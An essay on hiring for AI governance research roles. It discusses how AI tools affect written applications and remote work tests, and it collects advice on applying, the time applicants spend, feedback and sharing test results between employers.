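All of these studies used data from 2024 or earlier, when AI mostly improved the wording. By late 2026, an AI agent can find sources, read them, compare policy options and return a competent memo in minutes. A candidate whose work test asks for such a memo can have an agent do much of the reasoning as well as the writing. This weakens the best argument for judging people on writing, because a grader can still check whether the memo's reasoning holds up but can't tell how much of it the candidate did.

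GovAI's work tests are remote, so the employer can't know what software candidates have open. One response is to ban AI and trust people. Suppose 300 equally able candidates take a test, 30 of them ignore the ban, and AI raises their scores by one standard deviation. If the employer takes the top 30 scores, the rule-breakers would get about ten of the places. With a boost of only 0.22 standard deviations, the figure for cover letters in the Dutch experiment, they would get about four. Both boosts are only illustrations, but today's models probably help more than ChatGPT 3.5 did. An unsupervised ban therefore selects partly for dishonesty, which is a bad quality in a researcher.

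Another option is to allow AI and make the task harder. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Fradkin suggested that AI might improve the worst answers to a take-home data analysis but help real experts even more, if the task had a very high ceiling. Cowgill agreed that too many people can get close to the maximum on many tests, and that with more room to do better, using AI could reveal talent. A test like this would also be more like the job, since researchers now use AI at work.

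It is hard to find a task on which skilled candidates can still do better than AI alone. Cowgill gave mathematics as another example of a field where AI would help trained people more, but conceded that AI might now be able to solve the problems by itself. By late 2026, it can do so for a good deal of research mathematics. A policy memo may leave more room for judgement, for instance about which objection a minister would raise, but graders would need to know the subject well to recognise good judgement. Candidates who pay for better models would also have an advantage unless the employer provided one.

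The remaining option is to talk to candidates or watch them work. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' hiring experiment were willing to pay more for a background check when candidates had used ChatGPT, and in a follow-up survey they most often chose interviews as the alternative to text. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the full contract. Open Philanthropy's three-month trials were a more expensive version of this.

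None of this is practical for thousands of applicants, so the first written round remains the most exposed. Cowgill described AI improving weak pitches a lot and strong ones only a little, until they looked much alike. An employer that rejects most people at this stage would then be choosing between many similar applications near the cutoff. Benzell suggested on the podcast that confusion among middling candidates may not matter much to an employer who takes only the very best, but that is reassuring only if AI leaves the best clearly ahead, which Cowgill's description casts doubt on.

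### Rules on candidates' use of AI

In 2024, GovAI advertised for help with the "proliferation of AI-assisted applications". It didn't explain whether the problem was the number of these applications, their reliability or both, and it didn't say what it planned to do about them.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Guide for managing candidate use of AI in Recruitment*, from April 2026, is a useful comparison because government jobs also involve a lot of policy writing. It tells agencies to give candidates a set of principles on AI use, and suggests telling them which stages require unaided work. Agencies that want to assess AI skills can ask whether a candidate used AI, which tools and for which parts. Candidates who say yes should not lose credit. Those who don't disclose their use when asked may face follow-up questions or further checks, and agencies should disqualify anyone whose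 misuse of AI amounts to giving false or misleading information.

Disclosure has the same weakness as a ban, since a candidate can use AI and still tick "no". The Australian Public Service Commission deals with this partly by having panels check the claims in an application. Interviewers can ask what steps the candidate took on a project and why, and can put specific questions to referees. The Commission also questions the value of a 500–700 word pitch, which often produces general statements that make candidates hard to tell apart. It suggests two or three targeted questions instead. AI can answer those too, but specific answers give an interviewer more to follow up.

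Interviewing candidates about their work is a better check on a memo than on an abstract reasoning assessment. A candidate can explain why they recommended one policy over another, but a set of puzzle answers leaves little to discuss. An employer worried that candidates used AI on the puzzles would have to repeat the assessment under supervision.

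## What are applicants advised to do, and what does applying cost them?

Most of the published advice comes from people who have rejected many applicants. Few of them were hiring AI governance researchers, and none has published data on whether applicants who follow the advice do better. The advice is still useful as a record of what graders like and dislike.

### What to learn beforehand

Muehlhauser, who helped run Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, advised future candidates to practise writing short, clear explanations of their thinking on complicated topics and to post them online for feedback. Muehlhauser also suggested learning some statistics and microeconomics and practising Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities, but warned that all of these were personal suggestions and might not be worth the time.

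In *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke reports that people hiring in the field said junior researchers can underrate knowing a lot of facts, such as which powers an institution has, how developers train AI systems, how competition law works and how the US regulated cybersecurity. They thought "context", meaning knowledge of who in the field is working on what, was overrated because it is easy to pick up.

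Newer advice seems to disagree. In *How to become a better applicant in one week*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, a writer who has worked on seven hiring rounds says their most common negative finding in internal discussions of candidates was that somebody "seems sharp, but isn't familiar with AI safety". Jacob, who reviewed applications for the Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, says most of the applications that fell short came from people who hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS tells applicants to look at its research and calls fluency in its topics a key part of selection.

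The disagreement is mostly about what "context" means. Clarke's interviewees meant current activity in the field, whereas the others mainly want people to understand the problems. Reading an employer's recent reports takes a few evenings and covers much of what they ask for.

Jacob's team decided to interview nearly everyone who clearly explained the field's priorities. This could reward applicants for repeating the field's opinions. But Jacob disliked answers that seemed to guess at the "correct" view, so applicants who disagree with the priorities are probably better off explaining why than pretending to agree.

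Markus Anderljung of GovAI has suggested that people early in their careers work as research assistants, a job that researchers often arrange without advertising, or make a first attempt at an open question from a paper or research agenda. Michael Aird generally recommends putting most effort into jobs, mentors and training programmes, because structure and feedback help. He sees independent research as a test of fit lasting a few days, or as a fallback while waiting for replies. A short public post written over a weekend or two would fit both Aird's and Muehlhauser's advice.

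### The written application

The 80,000 Hours writer describes a hiring round with just under 800 applicants. Two people divided the applications, spent less than five minutes on each résumé and its three short answers, and rejected more than 90% before the work tests. Most of the writer's rejections were because nothing in the application set the person apart. A colleague, Nik Mastroddi, recalls trying to write cover letters in good prose, then learning as a recruiter that explicitly addressing the selection criteria mattered far more. Neither was describing a research job. GovAI's criteria for fellows include clear writing, so prose counts for more there, but a reader with five minutes will still check whether the application addresses the criteria.

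BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and governance, reviewed its rejections before a mid-2024 course and attributed 92% of them to four mistakes:

- 37% had an overly vague plan for using the course to do good.
- 32% misunderstood what the course was about.
- 17% had a plan with too many steps.
- 6% stated contradictory goals.

BlueDot was selecting students and doesn't report how many successful applicants made the same mistakes, but its invented examples are still helpful. In a weak one, the applicant wants to be "on the forefront" of safe AI and to gain a broad understanding. In a strong one, an actuary who wants to move into AI governance research has spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate how much AI will increase cybersecurity risk, and enjoyed it. Even a poor spreadsheet would show that the actuary has tried the work.

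Jacob found that AI-written applications consistently underperformed among the more than 700 that Lateral received. AI slightly improved weak applications, but they remained far below the required standard. It made good applicants seem more average because their reasoning and tone resembled everyone else's, so reviewers could miss their best ideas. Lateral discouraged AI use but didn't ban it. Jacob could only judge the applications that looked AI-written, so applicants who used AI well may have gone unnoticed.

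### A vague answer and a better one

Suppose an application asks, "Which AI policy question would you study, and why?" A vague answer might be:

> AI is transforming the global economy, and countries are racing to build the infrastructure it needs. I would study how governments can attract data centres while managing the risks. This requires policymakers, industry and civil society to work together, and my background in energy policy would help me contribute.

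The same applicant could have written:

> I would study whether slow grid connections are pushing American AI companies to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. I think they probably are (about 60%). GovAI compared a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each country and found similar total costs, so lower costs are unlikely to be the main attraction. Those estimates are provisional and leave out the time it takes to connect a very large site to the grid. If a site costs $4 billion and would earn $800 million a year after running costs, losing a year's earnings is as bad as a 20% rise in the cost of the site. I am least sure about politics, since companies may be going there for Emirati investment. I would start by comparing connection times for recent projects in Texas, Virginia and the UAE, and I will drop the idea if the UAE is no faster.

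The cost comparison is real and comes from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The dollar figures and the 60% are fictional.

The second answer avoids the vagueness BlueDot complains about by making a claim that could be wrong. It also sets out a chain of cause and effect, as Jacob recommends. The GovAI finding is the kind of concrete fact Clarke's interviewees wanted, and citing it shows that the applicant has read the employer's work. The calculation about delays is a Fermi estimate, which Muehlhauser suggests practising. The answer gives a probability and a manageable first step because GovAI's criteria for fellows include "comfort in expressing uncertainty" and good intuitions about which research is feasible. In the last sentence, the applicant says what would change their mind, which is part of being transparent about reasoning.

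An AI model could produce the second answer too, but an interviewer could then ask why 60% and why Virginia.

### Advice on work tests

Most of the advice on work tests is about following instructions and showing reasoning. In 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, the writer reports seeing smart people exceed the word limit, put their name on a test meant for blind grading, or forget to share the document. Time limits are often deliberately too short, so candidates should finish the most important part and add a note on what they would do next. The writer thinks that in a test of several hours, ten minutes of review is worth more than ten extra minutes of work. Even where the rules allow AI, the candidate's own contribution should be obvious.

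Calum Richards, a recruiter at GiveWell, gave similar advice in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), an online question-and-answer session. Richards thought candidates underestimate the value of writing plainly and directly, and of explaining, even roughly, how they reached their answers.

### Hours and odds

Applicants' own accounts give some idea of how long applying takes, but each is a single case. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag spent 22 hours in 2025 applying to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a mainly technical AI safety programme, and didn't get an offer. The written applications took 17 hours, a coding test two and a work test three. Yeedrag applied to seven programmes in all, which took about 60 hours, and received three offers. One was from ERA, whose application took only three and a half hours. Later applications were quicker because yeedrag could reuse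 polished answers from the MATS form.

Other people had longer searches. Dee Kathuria, a recruiting consultant at Open Philanthropy, took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours to find a job. Richards applied for around 80 jobs over hundreds of hours. Both ended up with jobs in recruitment, so their experience may look more encouraging than average. Another, anonymous job seeker counted 15 applications, seven interviews and 14 hours of work tests, and received no offer or feedback.

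In *On failing to get EA jobs*, Ávila (a pseudonym) described 18 rejections, mostly in the first round. One was from GovAI's summer fellowship. By June 2024, Ávila had added about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

Richards argues that applicants should be careful about reading much into rejections. If every application has a 1% chance of success, the chance of 20 rejections in a row is 82%. But an applicant's own chance may be far from the average, and someone with no chance would also get 20 rejections. Kathuria found late-stage rejections more informative, though still noisy.

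Applicants for GovAI's fellowships may collectively spend nearly as much time on the first round as the fellows later spend on research. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year for about 100 places, and it doesn't publish how long its form takes. If each application takes two hours, as ERA expects for its essay questions, applicants spend about 400 hours for each place. A twelve-week fellowship is about 480 hours of work.

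### Pay, and who can afford the time

Employers in this field usually pay for work tests. Muehlhauser reports that in 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave candidates invited to its three-month trial a salary, health insurance and help with housing, plus three months' severance if they didn't get the job. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew at any point, which Muehlhauser thought might mean that Open Philanthropy had lost fewer good candidates to its demanding process than it had feared.

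The 1% figure is weak evidence that the process deters few people. It leaves out people who saw the length of the process and never applied, and perhaps people who stopped replying. It is also a share of all applicants, including those who failed the résumé screen and so had little opportunity to withdraw. If that screen removed 90% of applicants (a made-up figure), 1% of the total would be 10% of those who remained.

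Paying applicants for work tests helps those who are short of money more than those who are short of time. In the 2025 question-and-answer session, a professional with 15 years' experience objected to a paid seven-hour test, which would take two free evenings or a whole weekend day. Evan Vandermeer, an Open Philanthropy recruiter, agreed that this was a huge commitment but thought a test for some jobs might keep providing useful information for up to seven or eight hours.

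The applicant had also argued, from the older validity figures, that work tests were barely better than structured interviews. Structured interviews have higher validity than work tests in the newer figures, which strengthens the complaint.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's length to its reliability, gives a rough estimate of how much extra hours improve a test. Suppose one hour of testing has a reliability of 0.5 and a two-hour test has a validity of 0.33. Extending the test to seven hours would raise its validity to about 0.38 if the added hours measure the same ability, which is a small gain for five more hours of everybody's time. A better reason to use a long test is that it can measure something different, such as whether a candidate can organise a messy question. Phil Zealley, who leads recruiting at Open Philanthropy, said the organisation was trying to shorten its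 hiring process by using one work test instead of two where feasible.

*Thank You For Your Time*, published in July 2024, reports a survey of 91 people looking for jobs in effective altruism, and interviews with 19 of them. Some interviewees couldn't take time away from work or family for tests and trials. One had no reliable computer or internet at home and could only apply from work. The respondents were volunteers from online job-seeking groups, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that its process can be "just not workable" for people who need a job soon. It accepted the risk of losing good candidates because it thought hiring without enough information was worse.

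Dropping work tests would hurt some of the people who have least access to the field. In *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, NatKiilu (2024), an early-career applicant in Africa, describes loving paid work tests but struggling with prompts such as "Why do you want this job?" For applicants like this, it would be better to shorten the written form, which is unpaid and which everyone has to complete. Ávila also recommends starting with short applications and asking for more of applicants' time only as their odds improve.

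### Feedback

Zealley said negative comments from Open Philanthropy's candidates were mainly about the length of the process and the lack of feedback. Richards said GiveWell now tells candidates throughout the process not to expect feedback on their performance. Ávila suggested that employers let applicants opt in to receiving one sentence on the main reason they were rejected, even if it is hurtful.

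*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, including GovAI. Nearly all of them invited people to reapply, and almost half recommended BlueDot's courses, which are little use to someone who has already taken them. A few organisations sent only a couple of generic sentences, while ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. A candidate who reached the third round at MATS received long, personal feedback on a work test, much of it AI-generated.

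Individual feedback on thousands of forms would take too much staff time, and a commenter on that post added that it can create legal risks in some countries. The commenter suggested instead telling all applicants what stronger candidates did that weaker ones didn't. This would take one email per round, and there seems to be no good reason not to send it, at least after a work test.

### Sharing results between employers

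Many candidates take similar tests for several employers, so sharing the results could save time. Organisations already refer candidates to each other informally. The 80,000 Hours writer got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism after a referral from Coefficient Giving, which had rejected the writer in 2018. One hiring manager has also borrowed another organisation's test and asked candidates to let that organisation see their results if they ever applied there. The manager said this worked well.

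More ambitious proposals would have employers share parts of the hiring process. A participant in the 2025 question-and-answer session suggested a yearly standardised test of skills such as reasoning transparency, which many employers could use. Another applicant replied that this would need a lot of coordination and that jobs require very different skills. In a separate discussion, people proposed a common first-round form. One commenter had found most hiring managers in favour, though some worried that the effort of applying would no longer show interest in the particular job. The rejection-letter post proposes a shared database of applicants, which it says is already under development, but raises doubts about data protection and whether organisations would trust each other's judgement.

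Ávila would share a CV but not test results or graders' evaluations, for fear that one failure would hurt a candidate in every later application. This objection is serious when a test is only moderately accurate. If a good candidate has a 30% chance of passing any one employer's test, the chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is 83%. If all five employers rely on the same result, the chance stays at 30%.

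Making sharing voluntary wouldn't fully solve this, since employers might assume that anyone who withholds a score did badly. Allowing retakes and deleting old results would help more. Ávila suggested keeping results for at most one year. Employers could also split the cost of supervising a shared test, and supervision would make it much harder for candidates to hand the work to an AI.
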